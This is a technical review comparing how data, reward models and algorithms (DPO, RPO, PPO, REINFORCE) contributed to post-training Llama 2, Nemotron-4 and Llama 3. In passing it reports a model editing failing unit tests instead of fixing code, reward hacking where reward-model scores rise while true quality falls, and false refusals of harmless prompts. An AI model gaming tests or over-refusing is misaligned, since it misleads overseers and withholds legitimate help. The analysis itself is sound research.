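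Ghost Attention has better evidence than most of the changes. It prepares fine-tuning data so that the model keeps following an instruction given at the start of a conversation. Meta generates responses with the instruction repeated in every user message, then trains on them with the instruction only in the first. In a human evaluation of whether the model remembered facts such as a persona or hobby, the model without this training recalled them 10% of the time at the fourth turn and never at the sixth. With the training, it recalled them every time up to the twentieth turn. This gain did not come from a better reward model or a new reinforcement learning algorithm.

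Several other gains have no figures. Touvron and colleagues say that results "notably improved" when Meta replaced millions of third-party SFT examples with several thousand of its own. OpenAI, by contrast, gave win rates when it compared its demonstrations with public collections. Touvron and colleagues also say that the choice of annotation vendor markedly affected the final model, and that after V3, reusing samples from all earlier versions brought considerable improvement, for which they expressly give no figures. Interconnects notes the lack of documentation on that last effect. Any of these changes could have mattered as much as the reward model, but outsiders cannot compare their effects.

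### How the choice of judge affects the result

Meta used three kinds of judge to compare Llama 2-Chat with ChatGPT (the GPT-3.5 version of March 2023).

| Judge | Prompts | Result for Llama 2-Chat |
|---|---|---|
| Meta's reward models | 584 for helpfulness, 1,586 for safety | Ahead on both after V3 |
| GPT-4 | The same | Over 60% for the latest version, a smaller lead than the reward models gave |
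| Human raters | About 4,000 for helpfulness | 36% wins, 31.5% ties, 32.5% losses |

With ties removed, human raters preferred Llama 2-Chat 52.6% of the time. GPT-4's figure may differ partly because it judged responses to a different set of prompts. The result also depended on the system prompt, the standing instructions placed before a conversation. In the main test, Meta gave ChatGPT the same system prompt as Llama 2-Chat. When Meta removed it from ChatGPT, Llama 2-Chat's win rate rose from 36% to 44%.

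A developer's own reward model can be expected to overrate the models trained with it. Suppose that a score is the sum of a response's quality and an independent error. The highest-scoring responses then tend to have both high quality and an error that raises their score, and rejection sampling trains the policy on those responses. If quality and error vary equally, only half of the rise in score is a rise in quality, and a judge with unrelated errors would measure only that half. Meta scored its models with its latest reward models, not necessarily those used to train them, but successive reward models shared much of their data and probably many of their errors.

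At each iteration, Meta chose among candidate models mainly by reward model score, and used human evaluation only for major versions. Touvron and colleagues recognise that reward scores could diverge from human preferences, and they describe several checks. Three annotators rated each response in a set on a seven-point scale, and responses with higher ratings had higher reward scores on average. Meta also scored its models with another reward model, trained on public preference data, and saw no divergence. That check was only partly independent, because Meta's own reward models had also been trained partly on public data.

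When Meta collected each new batch of annotations, it drew responses from both the new model and the previous one. Annotators' choices therefore gave a human win rate for each version over its predecessor, which was the most useful check available. The paper doesn't include those win rates, which would have let readers compare successive versions without the reward model's bias.

An average reward score can miss false refusals. In the experiment with added safety data, the average helpfulness score stayed level, but a separate classifier found that the model increasingly refused harmless requests that sounded dangerous, such as a recipe for "Christmas Crack", a sweet. Interconnects puts the refusal rate on such borderline prompts at up to 27%. On ordinary helpfulness prompts, the rate was about 0.05%, too low to noticeably affect the average score.

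Some of the improvement shows up in measurements that don't use Meta's reward models. Over several rounds of testing and retraining the 7B model, the number of prompts that produced an unsafe answer fell from 1.8 to 0.45 per tester per hour. On TruthfulQA, the share of the 70B model's answers that were both truthful and informative rose from 50.2% before post-training to 64.1% after. These results confirm that post-training helped, but they combine the effects of demonstrations, comparisons, safety training and both algorithms.

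### The case for fresh comparisons

Meta's strongest argument for its preference data is that weekly batches of new comparisons kept the reward model accurate as the chat model improved. With improvement, the chat model's responses become less like those the reward model was trained on, which can quickly make the reward model less accurate. Meta therefore gathered new comparisons from the latest chat models before each round of training.

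*Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) demonstrates the problem in a toy setting, where an action is a point on a plane and the true reward is known. A small reward model was accurate at first but became less so as the policy changed, and the true reward rose and then fell. Retraining the reward model with more weight on examples typical of the current policy restored its accuracy near that policy. After three such rounds the policy was close to optimal, while ordinary PPO stalled. The experiment supports Meta's diagnosis, though it fixed the problem by reweighting existing data rather than buying new labels. *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026) also aims to keep the reward model accurate as the policy changes, by updating it during training with information from the policy.

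For full-size chat models the evidence is thinner. Lambert regards comparisons of the current model's responses as important, but describes the need for them as "not well documented" and cites Llama 2's repeated rounds as indirect support. Each round also made the dataset larger, so any gain could have come from having more comparisons rather than newer ones. Testing this would require a reward model trained on the same number of comparisons, all between responses from the first chat model. Outsiders can't run that test on Meta's data because Meta never released it, and Lambert knows of no open model whose developer has published all its human preference data and how it was collected.

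## Nemotron-4 340B and the reward model that builds training data

Nvidia used roughly 20,000 human-annotated examples to post-train Nemotron-4 340B, which it released in June 2024. Half were for SFT and half were preference data, according to the *Nemotron-4 340B Technical Report* (2024). Meta had collected 1.4 million human comparisons for Llama 2, a smaller model released a year earlier. Language models generated over 98% of Nemotron's post-training data. A reward model trained on the human preference data filtered and ranked much of it, so the reward model's contribution is hard to separate from that of the data.

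### Ten thousand rated pairs

*HelpSteer2* (Wang, Dong and colleagues, 2024) describes the preference data, which has 10,681 prompts, most from ChatGPT conversations that users had shared, with two responses each. About 1,000 annotators in the United States rated each response from 0 to 4 on helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity. At least three people rated every response, and Nvidia kept the three ratings that agreed best. Nvidia and its vendor threw out about half of the annotations. Agreement on helpfulness rose from 0.47 to 0.79, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, though discarding ratings that disagree raises this figure automatically.

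To build the reward model, Nvidia trained its 340B base model to predict the five ratings, which are combined in a weighted sum to give an overall score. Nvidia argued that this design separates helpfulness from length better than training on pairs does. A later experiment found little difference between the two approaches. Wang, Bukharin and colleagues (2024), in *HelpSteer2-Preference*, released pairwise preferences for the HelpSteer2 responses and trained both kinds of reward model from the same starting model. On RewardBench, a public test of 2,985 pairs with a known better response, the best rating-based model scored 93.0. The best pairwise (Bradley–Terry) model trained from scratch scored 92.7, using a loss that gave more weight to strong preferences. A model trained with the ordinary loss scored 91.5.

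The 340B reward model scored 92.0 on RewardBench, the highest score at the time. The choice of data mattered more than the size of the model. With Llama 3 70B as the base, training on HelpSteer2 gave a score of 88.8, compared with 79.1, 73.9 and 66.1 for three older public datasets. Keeping HelpSteer2 and moving to the 340B base added only 3.2 points. The older datasets may have been at some disadvantage, because Wang, Dong and colleagues trained on them with the settings they had chosen for HelpSteer2.

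### Filtering and ranking

To create data for supervised fine-tuning (SFT), Nvidia used a language model to generate both sides of three-turn dialogues between a user and an assistant. The reward model scored each dialogue, and Nvidia dropped those that scored below a threshold.

For preference training, several intermediate versions of the model answered each prompt. If the prompt had a known mathematical answer or an instruction that a Python program could check, that check determined which response was better. For other prompts, Nvidia at first used an LLM judge. It had the judge compare each pair twice, swapping the order of the responses, and kept the pair only if the two verdicts agreed. It later ranked responses by reward score instead, because the reward model was more accurate on RewardBench's Chat-Hard category, where the better response is difficult to spot. The LLM judge was right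 54% of the time, barely better than guessing, while the reward model was right 87% of the time.

Nvidia doesn't name the judge where it reports that figure. Its results list GPT-4 (the January 2024 version) at 74% on the same category, so a stronger judge would have closed more than half the gap. Nvidia also didn't report training the same model once on pairs ranked by the judge and once on pairs ranked by the reward model, so the effect of the 33-point difference in ranking accuracy on the finished assistant is unknown.

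The model that generated the responses also changed. Mixtral-8x7B-Instruct, a smaller model from the French company Mistral, generated the first round of data. Nvidia used that data to post-train an early checkpoint of its own model, which then generated better data for a later checkpoint. Nvidia credits both the stronger base model and the better data for the improvement, but gives no figures for either.

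### A loss that uses the size of the gap

Nvidia first applied DPO and found that chosen and rejected responses both became less probable, a known weakness of the method. Gains on one benchmark also usually came with losses on another. To limit these problems, Nvidia added a small SFT loss on the chosen responses and used the reward model to select pairs whose chosen response was good.

Nvidia blamed part of the problem on DPO's indifference to how much better the chosen response is. Its alternative, reward-aware preference optimization (RPO), trains the policy to reproduce the reward model's estimate of the difference. Let $a$ be the gap between the two responses according to the policy, which is the quantity inside $\sigma$ in the DPO loss. Let $b = \eta\,\big(r(x,y_c) - r(x,y_r)\big)$ be the gap according to the reward model, multiplied by a constant $\eta$ that Nvidia set to 1. The loss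 is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{RPO}} = \sigma(b)\log\frac{\sigma(b)}{\sigma(a)} + \big(1-\sigma(b)\big)\log\frac{1-\sigma(b)}{1-\sigma(a)}$$

which is zero when $a = b$ and grows as they move apart. DPO is the special case in which $b$ is infinite, as Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Reward-aware Preference Optimization*, prove.

Suppose the reward model scores two pairs, one with a gap of 0.2 and one with a gap of 2. The slope of the loss determines how strongly training widens the policy's gap, $a$. This strength is $1-\sigma(a)$ for DPO and $\sigma(b)-\sigma(a)$ for RPO, where $b$ is the reward model's gap.

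| | Pair with reward gap 0.2 | Pair with reward gap 2 |
|---|---|---|
| DPO, at the start ($a=0$) | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| RPO, at the start ($a=0$) | 0.05 | 0.38 |
| DPO, once $a=2$ | 0.12 | 0.12 |
| RPO, once $a=2$ | −0.33 | 0 |

DPO treats the pairs identically and keeps widening the gap between the chosen and rejected responses indefinitely. RPO initially pushes about eight times harder on the clear-cut pair than on the nearly equal one, and it stops when the policy's gap on the clear-cut pair reaches 2. If the gap on the nearly equal pair gets that large, RPO shrinks it. RPO therefore uses more information from the reward model than DPO does, so an improvement from RPO would be partly due to the reward model.

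### The stage table

Nvidia ran SFT in two steps, first on 800,000 coding examples and then on 200,000 general ones, followed by DPO and three rounds of RPO. In the table, MT-Bench is a set of 80 two-turn questions whose answers GPT-4 grades from 1 to 10. GSM8K consists of grade-school math problems and HumanEval of programming problems. IFEval uses a program to check whether responses follow instructions, such as those on length and format, and its score is the percentage of prompts for which the model followed every instruction.

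| | Code SFT | General SFT | DPO | RPO 1 | RPO 2 | RPO 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MT-Bench | 6.79 | 7.99 | 7.90 | 8.21 | 8.31 | 8.22 |
| GSM8K | 77.6 | 87.9 | 88.5 | 91.1 | 91.8 | 92.3 |
| HumanEval | 70.7 | 66.5 | 67.1 | 70.7 | 68.3 | 73.2 |
| IFEval | 46.4 | 61.4 | 61.7 | 78.2 | 79.9 | 79.9 |

The largest gains on MT-Bench and GSM8K came with general SFT. Wang, Dong and colleagues saw a similar pattern in Llama 3 70B. Replacing a crowd-sourced SFT dataset with a mostly synthetic one, much of it written by an earlier Nemotron-4 340B, raised MT-Bench from 6.75 to 7.96. The best of their preference-training methods then raised it to 8.28. Distillation from a stronger model therefore added more than the reward model and the training algorithm combined. One of the same methods added 0.69 when they started from the crowd-sourced data, so the reward model helped more where the SFT data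 was poor.

RPO's most striking result is the first round's rise on IFEval from 61.7 to 78.2. The test has about 540 prompts, according to *Cross-Relational Preference Learning for Better LLM Instruction Following* (2026), so the model passed about 89 more of them. That gain is too large to be due to chance, but the second round's gain of about nine prompts could easily be. The rise on MT-Bench from 7.90 to 8.22 is much less secure, because Sun and colleagues found that MT-Bench scores fluctuated too much during training to distinguish two training sets that other measures could distinguish.

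Even the IFEval gain is not evidence for the new loss by itself, because Nvidia changed several other things at the same point.

| | DPO | RPO |
|---|---|---|
| Preference pairs | 160,000 | 300,000 |
| Filtering of chosen responses | Strict | Looser |
| Weight of the added SFT loss | Tuned between 0.00001 and 0.001 | 0.00001 |
| KL coefficient $\beta$ | Tuned between 0.0003 and 0.003 | Tuned between 0.001 and 1 |
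| Starting point | SFT model | DPO model, then the previous round's model |
| Amount of training | One pass | Three rounds |

Nvidia did not report another round of DPO on the 300,000 pairs from the same checkpoint, which would have shown how much the loss contributed. Human raters compared only the final model with GPT-4. On 136 prompts, they preferred Nvidia's model 28% of the time and rated the two as tied 47% of the time.

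### Training on the benchmark's own templates

Nvidia made its instruction-following prompts by taking a synthetic request, such as one for an essay on machine learning, and adding an instruction such as "Your response should have three paragraphs." The instructions came from templates in the paper that introduced the IFEval test, so the model had practised the kinds of instruction in IFEval, though not its actual prompts. A Python program, not the reward model, chose the better response in each pair of responses to these prompts.

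Pyatkin, Malik and colleagues (2025), in *Generalizing Verifiable Instruction Following*, mention Nemotron-4 340B as an example of this practice and measure its effect. They trained a model on 29 templates of their own plus between 5 and 25 of IFEval's. IFEval scores were highest with all 25, while scores on a new test with 58 unfamiliar constraints depended much less on how many IFEval templates they included. Training on IFEval's templates with different numbers, such as limits of 20 to 40 sentences when the test uses 1 to 20, consistently gave lower IFEval scores than training on the test's own range. IFEval scores evidently depend partly on familiarity with the test's specific templates and number ranges.

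The 8B version of Tülu 3 scored 82.4 on IFEval and only 28.9 on the new test. That gap overstates the overfitting because Pyatkin and colleagues deliberately chose difficult constraints, such as keeping a 2:1 ratio of statements to questions.

The templates don't explain why the IFEval score rose sharply with RPO but barely changed with DPO. Nvidia divided its prompts between SFT and preference training, so the model had probably already trained on the templates before RPO. The rise could be due to a larger share of instruction-following pairs among the 300,000, but Nvidia doesn't give the share in either dataset.

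Nvidia's next use of RPO suggests that the data mattered. *Llama-Nemotron* (2025) reports two rounds of RPO on a 49B model, with HelpSteer2 prompts and a general reward model. The score on Arena Hard, a set of 500 difficult user requests with answers judged by an LLM, rose from 69.1 to 88.1. Every other benchmark except IFEval also improved. For the smallest model in the family, Nvidia aimed a round of RPO at instruction following, and IFEval without extended reasoning rose from 69.9 after SFT to 82.1. RPO raised IFEval only where the training data targeted it, though the two models differ in too many ways for a controlled comparison.

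### DPO and RPO on the same data

Sun and colleagues, also at Nvidia, ran the missing comparison between DPO and RPO on smaller models. They treated the 340B reward model's scores as ground truth, in place of human judgments. They started with Llama 3 models fine-tuned on Nemotron's responses (the SFT models), sampled several answers to each of 120,000 user prompts, and scored the answers with the reward model. They then trained the SFT models with DPO and RPO on the same pairs of answers, tuning the settings separately for each method. They measured the percentage of test prompts on which the reward model scored the new model's answer above the SFT model's.

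| Method | 8B | 70B |
|---|---|---|
| DPO | 70.5 | 81.7 |
| RPO | 69.1 | 78.7 |

The 8B figures are averages of three runs, with overlapping margins of error, and the 70B figures come from single runs. RPO did no better than DPO in this experiment, although RPO used the exact reward gaps and DPO used only which response scored higher. The experiment didn't test whether RPO better protects other abilities, which was one of Nvidia's original reasons for it.

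Repeating the training had a much larger effect. Three rounds of plain DPO on the 8B model, each with fresh responses from the current model, raised the win rate from 68.0% to 76.1% and then to 83.0%. Nvidia's three rounds of RPO on Nemotron-4 could have helped for the same reason, regardless of the loss function.

### Changing the reward model and the algorithm

Wang, Bukharin and colleagues varied both ingredients, though not in every combination. They started from Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, which Meta had already post-trained, and compared DPO, PPO and REINFORCE, an older reinforcement learning algorithm. Their version of REINFORCE samples four responses to a prompt and compares each one's reward with the average of the other three, so it doesn't need the value model that PPO uses. The AlpacaEval scores below are corrected for length.

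| Training | Reward model's RewardBench score | Arena Hard | AlpacaEval | Mean response length (characters) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 55.7 | 38.1 | 1,729 |
| DPO | – | 52.8 | 40.4 | 1,502 |
| PPO | 88.8 | 49.3 | 38.2 | 1,506 |
| PPO | 94.1 | 58.6 | 43.8 | 1,843 |
| REINFORCE | 94.1 | 85.0 | 57.6 | 2,200 |

With the better reward model held fixed, replacing PPO with REINFORCE added 26.4 points on Arena Hard. This is one of the largest differences between algorithms in any of these reports, even though the search for good settings was wider for PPO. Longer responses may explain part of the gain, since the lead shrinks to 13.8 points on AlpacaEval. The gain was also limited to chat, as scores for general knowledge and mathematics moved by less than a point.

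Under PPO, the better reward model added 9.3 points. This comparison is less controlled, because PPO ran for two rounds with the better reward model and one with the weaker one. There is also no result for REINFORCE with the weaker reward model. A score near 76 would mean that the effects of the algorithm and the reward model add up, while a much lower score would mean that REINFORCE helps only with a good reward model.

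Sun and colleagues' results favour the second possibility. They ran a version of RPO that, like PPO, trains on responses the policy writes during training. The 70B model's win rate reached 85.7% when the true judge scored those responses, but only 52.9% when a reward model trained on the judge's preferences scored them. With the trained reward model, its scores kept rising while the judge's fell. For the 8B model, the win rates were 78.6% and 57.3%. Only the reward model changed, which is the kind of test needed to check Meta's claim about Llama 2. This test is extreme, however, because the better reward model also judged the results and so could not be wrong.

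The two studies got different results for DPO. It easily beat training with a learned reward model in Sun and colleagues' experiment, but scored 32 points below REINFORCE in Wang, Bukharin and colleagues'. The training pairs are a likely reason for the difference. Sun and colleagues trained DPO on the policy's own responses to 120,000 prompts, while Wang, Bukharin and colleagues used 6,766 pairs written mostly by other models. The studies also used different judges. GPT-4 compared the responses in the earlier study, while the later one scored the results with the same model that had labelled the training pairs.

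## Llama 3 and the choice of simpler training

Meta released its first Llama 3 chat models, with 8 and 70 billion parameters, in April 2024. *Introducing Meta Llama 3* (Meta, 2024) listed SFT, rejection sampling, PPO and DPO as the training methods. Three months later, Meta released Llama 3.1, which added a 405-billion-parameter model and dropped PPO. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (Grattafiori, Dubey et al., 2024) explains the choice of DPO over PPO only briefly and devotes most of its account of post-training to data.

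### Six rounds

Meta went through the same steps six times:

1. Annotators talked with Meta's latest models and, at each turn, compared responses from two of them. They rated the strength of each preference on a four-level scale. For some prompts they also improved the chosen response, either by editing it or by telling the model what to fix.
2. Meta trained a reward model on the comparisons from all rounds so far.
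3. For each of the annotators' prompts, the best recent chat model generated typically 10 to 30 responses, and the reward model picked one.
4. Meta fine-tuned the pretrained model on these picks, on synthetic data for particular skills and on a little human-curated data.
5. Meta trained the resulting SFT model with DPO, mainly on the newest comparisons.

Meta also averaged the weights of models trained with different data or settings. Each round of SFT started from the pretrained model, so one round improved the next mainly by supplying better data.

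Meta used its reward model to select SFT data. DPO then trained the policy directly on the annotators' choices, without scores from the reward model. PPO would have used the reward model's scores throughout training, and Nvidia used its reward model to rank the pairs for preference training. A flaw in Meta's reward model could put poor responses into the SFT data, but the policy couldn't learn to exploit that flaw over thousands of updates.

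The annotators' comparisons therefore influence the policy twice, through the reward model's picks and through DPO. Meta published no run that picked responses at random instead, so the reward model's share of the gain is unknown. Under the simple model of rejection sampling from the Llama 2 case, going from 10 candidates to 30 increases the gain in quality by about a third, even with the same reward model. For tool use, such as calling a search engine, Meta skipped rejection sampling because it saw no gain on its benchmarks.

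### What supports the choice of DPO

Grattafiori and colleagues write that they explored PPO, but that DPO needed less compute for large models and performed better, especially on instruction-following tests like IFEval. They also chose DPO because, according to their introduction, more complex reinforcement learning algorithms are often less stable and harder to scale. They give no scores for PPO. They also don't state which model they tried it on, which reward model it used, how long it ran, how much they tuned it, or whether it had the same data and compute as DPO.

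The claim about compute is plausible because PPO must generate responses as it trains and keep several models in memory. When Ivison and colleagues trained a 13B model, PPO took three days on a large pod of Google's TPU chips. DPO took nine hours on a pod no larger, so it used at most an eighth of the chip time.

The claim about performance is harder to assess. On matched data, Ivison and colleagues found that PPO did slightly better than DPO, and that PPO's IFEval score depends on when training stops. In an extended run of their best model, IFEval peaked about halfway through the first pass over the prompts and then fell, while the score on AlpacaEval 2, a chat test, kept rising. A team that picked its PPO checkpoint by chat quality could end up with a poor IFEval score. There is no sign that Meta did this, but a fair comparison would have to rule it out.

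Meta also modified DPO. It left formatting tokens out of the loss because including them could make the model repeat itself or stop abruptly. Like Nvidia, it added an SFT loss on the chosen responses. It also used new comparisons in every round, which may have mattered more than either change to the loss.

A later experiment at Meta supports that last possibility. In *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs*, Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues (2025) started from the 8B Llama 3.1 chat model and varied how often they updated the copy that generated the training responses. In offline DPO, the starting model generated them all. In online DPO, the copy always matched the model being trained. They also tried GRPO (Group Relative Policy Optimization), a variant of PPO that replaces the value model with the average reward of several responses to the same prompt. They ran separate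 training for mathematics, where an automatic check scored the responses, and for chat, where a fixed reward model scored them.

| Training | Math500 accuracy (%) | AlpacaEval win rate, corrected for length (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 47.4 | 27.3 |
| Offline DPO | 53.7 | 53.2 |
| DPO, copy updated every 10 steps | 57.2 | 81.6 |
| Online DPO | 58.7 | 83.1 |
| GRPO | 58.1 | 75.2 |

Fresh responses improved DPO substantially, particularly in chat. When both methods used them, GRPO had no advantage over DPO. In mathematics, even an update every 100 steps was enough, with a score of 58.9. These results come from an 8B model that Meta had already post-trained, so they can't establish what happened at 405B. But they make Meta's experience more plausible, because DPO with new pairs in each of six rounds is probably stronger than DPO on a fixed dataset. Llama 3's version was still not fully online,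 since earlier models generated each round's pairs.

The safest conclusion is that DPO was good enough to produce a strong 405B model, and that Meta saw too little benefit from PPO to justify using it. The evidence doesn't show that DPO is the better algorithm. Interconnects' *A recipe for frontier model post-training* quotes a member of the Llama 3 team as saying that the simple loop performed best, but also giving organisational reasons for the choice: the loop was reproducible, and it let people work separately on coding or mathematics and feed their data into the same process. Interconnects regards such choices as mostly a matter of simplicity and expects online reinforcement learning to have the higher ceiling.

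### The reward model

Meta published its reward models' accuracy for Llama 2, but "The Llama 3 Herd of Models" gives no such figure. It reports that Meta dropped Llama 2's margin term, which had added at most half a point of accuracy, because the term helped less as the data grew.

Meta also discarded near-ties, training the reward model and DPO only on pairs in which annotators had rated the chosen response "better" or "significantly better". This is sensible if labels on close pairs are mostly noise, and Llama 2's helpfulness reward model had agreed with those labels only 54.7% of the time. However, picking the best of 30 responses from one model often means choosing between close candidates, and the filter removes training examples of that kind. It may also have made the margin less useful, since the margin depended on how strongly annotators preferred a response, and only two of the four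 preference levels remained. Meta reported no ablation of the filter.

Meta scored SFT examples with both its reward model and a Llama 3 model, and the two scores often disagreed. A reward model score counted as high if it was in the top quarter. The Llama 3 model graded general English examples on accuracy, instruction following and tone, and code examples on bugs and user intention. Only full marks counted as high. Meta kept any example that either method rated highly, because combining them gave the best recall on an internal test set.

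Recall is the share of good examples that a filter keeps. A filter that accepts everything either method accepts can't have lower recall than either method alone, so the result was guaranteed. The result doesn't show which method was right when the two disagreed, or how many poor examples the combined filter accepted.

### Gains from work on data

Meta generated 2.7 million synthetic examples to improve coding. Distillation from a larger model significantly improved the 8B and 70B models. The 405B model had no larger model to learn from. Training it on its own output didn't help and sometimes made it worse.

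Meta solved this problem with execution feedback, which produced about a million of the examples. Llama 3 wrote a solution to a programming problem, and a parser and a linter (a program that flags likely mistakes) checked the code. Llama 3 then wrote unit tests, and Meta ran them. If the code failed any check, the model received the error messages and tried again. Meta kept only the dialogues that ended with code that passed every check. About 20% of solutions were wrong at first and then corrected.

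The checks show which programs run and pass their tests, which the model's output alone does not. Meta used this information to filter SFT data, while RLVR uses the same kind of information as a reward. The checks were imperfect because the model could respond to a failed test by changing the test instead of the code.

Stricter filtering lowered Llama 3's benchmark scores in one case. For code responses that Meta couldn't simply run, an earlier Llama 3 model gave one point for correctness and one for style, and Meta at first kept only responses that earned both points. Scores fell mainly because this removed too many of the hardest prompts, and Meta recovered the loss by revising responses to hard prompts until they passed. Elsewhere in the pipeline, Meta deliberately favoured difficult examples by grouping similar dialogues, ranking the dialogues in each group by quality multiplied by difficulty,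 and dropping those too similar to ones it had already kept.

SFT on short examples alone damaged the model's ability to handle long inputs. Meta found that mixing in 0.1% synthetic long examples gave the best balance between performance on short and long inputs. These examples averaged about 38,000 tokens, against 846 for the SFT data as a whole, so they made up about 5% of the tokens.

Grattafiori and colleagues support these claims to very different degrees.

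| Data work | Reported result | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Annotators' edited responses | None given separately | No ablation |
| Training the 405B model on its own code | No help, sometimes harm | Initial experiments, no scores |
| Execution feedback | Overcame that problem | No scores with and without it |
| Translating code into less common languages | Significant improvement in those languages | No scores without it |
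| Strict filtering of code responses | Lower benchmark scores | Before-and-after comparison, no scores |
| General quality and difficulty filtering | Best recall from combined quality scores | Test of the quality filter, not of the chat model |
| 0.1% long-context data | Best balance of short and long tasks | Ablations, no scores |
| Mix of safety and helpfulness data | 8B models need a larger share of safety data than 70B models | Ablations, with results in a chart |

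Only the safety experiments come with published results, and in them the best data mix depended on model size. Size also mattered when the training problems from GSM8K and MATH were added near the end of pretraining. This improved the 8B model's scores by 24.0% and 6.4%, but did almost nothing for the 405B model. A data ablation on a small model may therefore be weak evidence about how the same data would affect a large one.

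Outside researchers have used the 8B base model to test one part of the case that gains come from data. *Fixing It in Post* (2025) compares three SFT mixtures, each followed by DPO on the same preference data. The mixture selected for quality and diversity gave better results after SFT, and the improvement remained after DPO. SFT data can evidently make a lasting difference even when the preference data and the algorithm stay the same.

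### How many comparisons?

In Meta's preference data for Llama 3, general English accounts for 82% of the comparisons, coding for 7%, reasoning and tools for 6%, and other languages for 5%. Meta doesn't give the total number of comparisons. It mentions only "millions of human instructions and preference judgments", which combines two kinds of data. For Llama 2, it gave an exact count of comparisons.

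Other sources don't give the number of comparisons either. Meta's model card, *Llama 3.1 8B*, mentions over 25 million synthetic examples in the fine-tuning data. Kili Technology, a data-labelling company, cites 10 million human-annotated examples from the card for the April models, but doesn't separate comparisons from other annotations. Interconnects estimates that Meta spent at least $10–20 million on preference data, based on Llama 2's numbers and on rumours. Without a count, outsiders can't work out how much each additional comparison improved the model, or check how large the dataset was when the margin term stopped helping.

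Coding, reasoning and tools make up 13% of the comparisons but 36% of the SFT examples, which suggests that SFT data contributed a lot to the improvement in those areas. In April, however, Meta had said that learning from preference rankings greatly improved reasoning and coding. It explained that a model sometimes produces a correct line of reasoning on a question it struggles with but fails to select it. Both kinds of data may have helped, and Meta gave no scores that would separate their effects.

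### From Llama 3 to Llama 3.1

Meta's model card shows that the base models' scores on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, barely changed between the two releases, while many of the chat models' scores rose sharply.

| | Llama 3 8B | Llama 3.1 8B | Llama 3 70B | Llama 3.1 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU, base model | 66.7 | 66.7 | 79.5 | 79.3 |
| MATH, chat model | 29.1 | 51.9 | 51.0 | 68.0 |
| HumanEval, chat model | 60.4 | 72.6 | 81.7 | 80.5 |
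| IFEval, chat model | 76.8 | 80.4 | 82.9 | 87.5 |

Better post-training is the most likely explanation for most of the rise on MATH, though the card gives no MATH scores for the base models. IFEval scores improved after Meta dropped PPO, which fits its statement about DPO. But Meta also changed the data and, according to *Introducing Llama 3.1* (2024), used the 405B model to improve the smaller models' post-training. The comparison therefore can't separate the effect of a better algorithm from the effects of distillation or more synthetic data.

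### Data, scale and simplicity

Grattafiori and colleagues conclude that a focus on "high-quality data, scale, and simplicity consistently yielded the best results". This conclusion covers all of Llama 3's development, and "scale" refers largely to pretraining, which used almost 50 times as much compute as pretraining the largest Llama 2 model. They also credit performance gains mainly to data quality, diversity and training scale when explaining why they kept a conventional model architecture. Neither statement separates the post-training gains due to data from those due to the algorithm.

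"The Llama 3 Herd of Models" claims that DPO performed better than PPO, but its conclusion is more cautious about complex methods. It reports that in preliminary experiments, the benefits of more complex architectures and training recipes did not outweigh the added complexity, which could be true even if a complex method produced a slightly better model.

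## The Allen Institute's test of data, algorithm, reward model and prompts

Unlike Meta, Ivison and colleagues at the Allen Institute for AI and the University of Washington published scores that separate the effects of preference data and the training algorithm. They started from Tülu 2 13B, an SFT version of Llama 2 13B, and trained it with DPO on each of 14 preference datasets. They then compared DPO with PPO on five of the datasets, and tested PPO with better reward models and finally with different prompts.

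They tested each model on 11 benchmarks in six categories: factuality, reasoning, coding, truthfulness, safety and instruction following. The averages below weight the six categories equally. The best result at each step gives this sequence:

| Training | Average score | Change |
|---|---|---|
| SFT only | 56.8 | |
| DPO on the best preference dataset | 61.0 | +4.2 |
| PPO on the same dataset, 13B reward model | 62.2 | +1.2 |
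| PPO with a 70B reward model | 62.8 | +0.6 |
| The same, with more mathematics and coding prompts | 62.4 | −0.4 |

Ivison and colleagues rank preference data first, followed by the algorithm, the reward model and the prompts. The 4.2 points they credit to data include the effect of adding DPO at all, and come from the best of 14 datasets. The median dataset raised the average score by only 0.4 points, and three datasets lowered it.

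### Data against algorithm

The comparison on five datasets is a better test of the ranking because it includes every combination of dataset and algorithm. Ivison and colleagues cut the larger datasets to 60,908 pairs to match the amount of data, but the Chatbot Arena set, from a website where visitors vote on models' answers, had only 20,465.

| Dataset | Source of the preferences | DPO | PPO |
|---|---|---|---|
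| Chatbot Arena (2023) | Website visitors | 54.7 | 55.9 |
| StackExchange | Votes on posted answers | 56.7 | 57.3 |
| HH-RLHF | Human annotators | 57.8 | 57.9 |
| Nectar | Language model | 58.4 | 58.7 |
| UltraFeedback | GPT-4 | 61.0 | 62.2 |

The datasets rank in the same order under both algorithms. Replacing Chatbot Arena with UltraFeedback adds 6.3 points under either DPO or PPO, and replacing DPO with PPO adds 1.2 points on either dataset. The gain credited to each change here is therefore the same whichever one a developer counts first.

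PPO's average advantage over DPO across all five datasets is 0.7 points. Ivison and colleagues report it as statistically significant, and a paired test on the five differences gives a $t$ value of about 3.0, just above the threshold of 2.78. The advantage is probably real but small, and the differences on individual skills are larger. PPO scored 2.9 points higher than DPO in coding and 2.5 points lower in truthfulness. Its 2.3-point advantage in safety came entirely from the Chatbot Arena dataset, where it scored 12.1 points higher.

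DPO's average score ranged from 51.5 to 61.0 across all 14 datasets. Comparing that range with the difference between two algorithms exaggerates the effect of data, because the range is between the best and worst of many options. The average difference between two datasets picked at random is a fairer comparison, and at 2.5 points it is still well above the difference between the algorithms.

### What made one dataset better than another

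The low end of the range mostly reflects low safety scores. Training on Chatbot Arena votes cut the safety score from 91.8 to 67.3 with the 2023 data and to 58.1 with the 2024 data. Ivison and colleagues suggest that the site's volunteers tend to prefer more toxic answers. Without the safety category, the range shrinks from 9.5 points to 5.5, and both Chatbot Arena models beat the SFT model.

At the high end, UltraFeedback raised truthfulness by 12.7 points and instruction following by 8.6, which together make up about five sixths of its total gain. No dataset moved factuality by more than a point. The choice of preference data therefore affected how the model answered much more than what it knew. Part of the gain in instruction following may reflect a shared judge, since GPT-4 both rated the responses in UltraFeedback and compares answers in AlpacaEval, one of the benchmarks in that category.

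Several smaller comparisons help to show which properties of the data were important:

- **Labels.** GPT-4 gave each UltraFeedback response an overall rating and separate ratings for several aspects of quality. Choosing pairs by the average of the separate ratings raised the score from 60.3 to 61.0, as much as PPO's average advantage over DPO.
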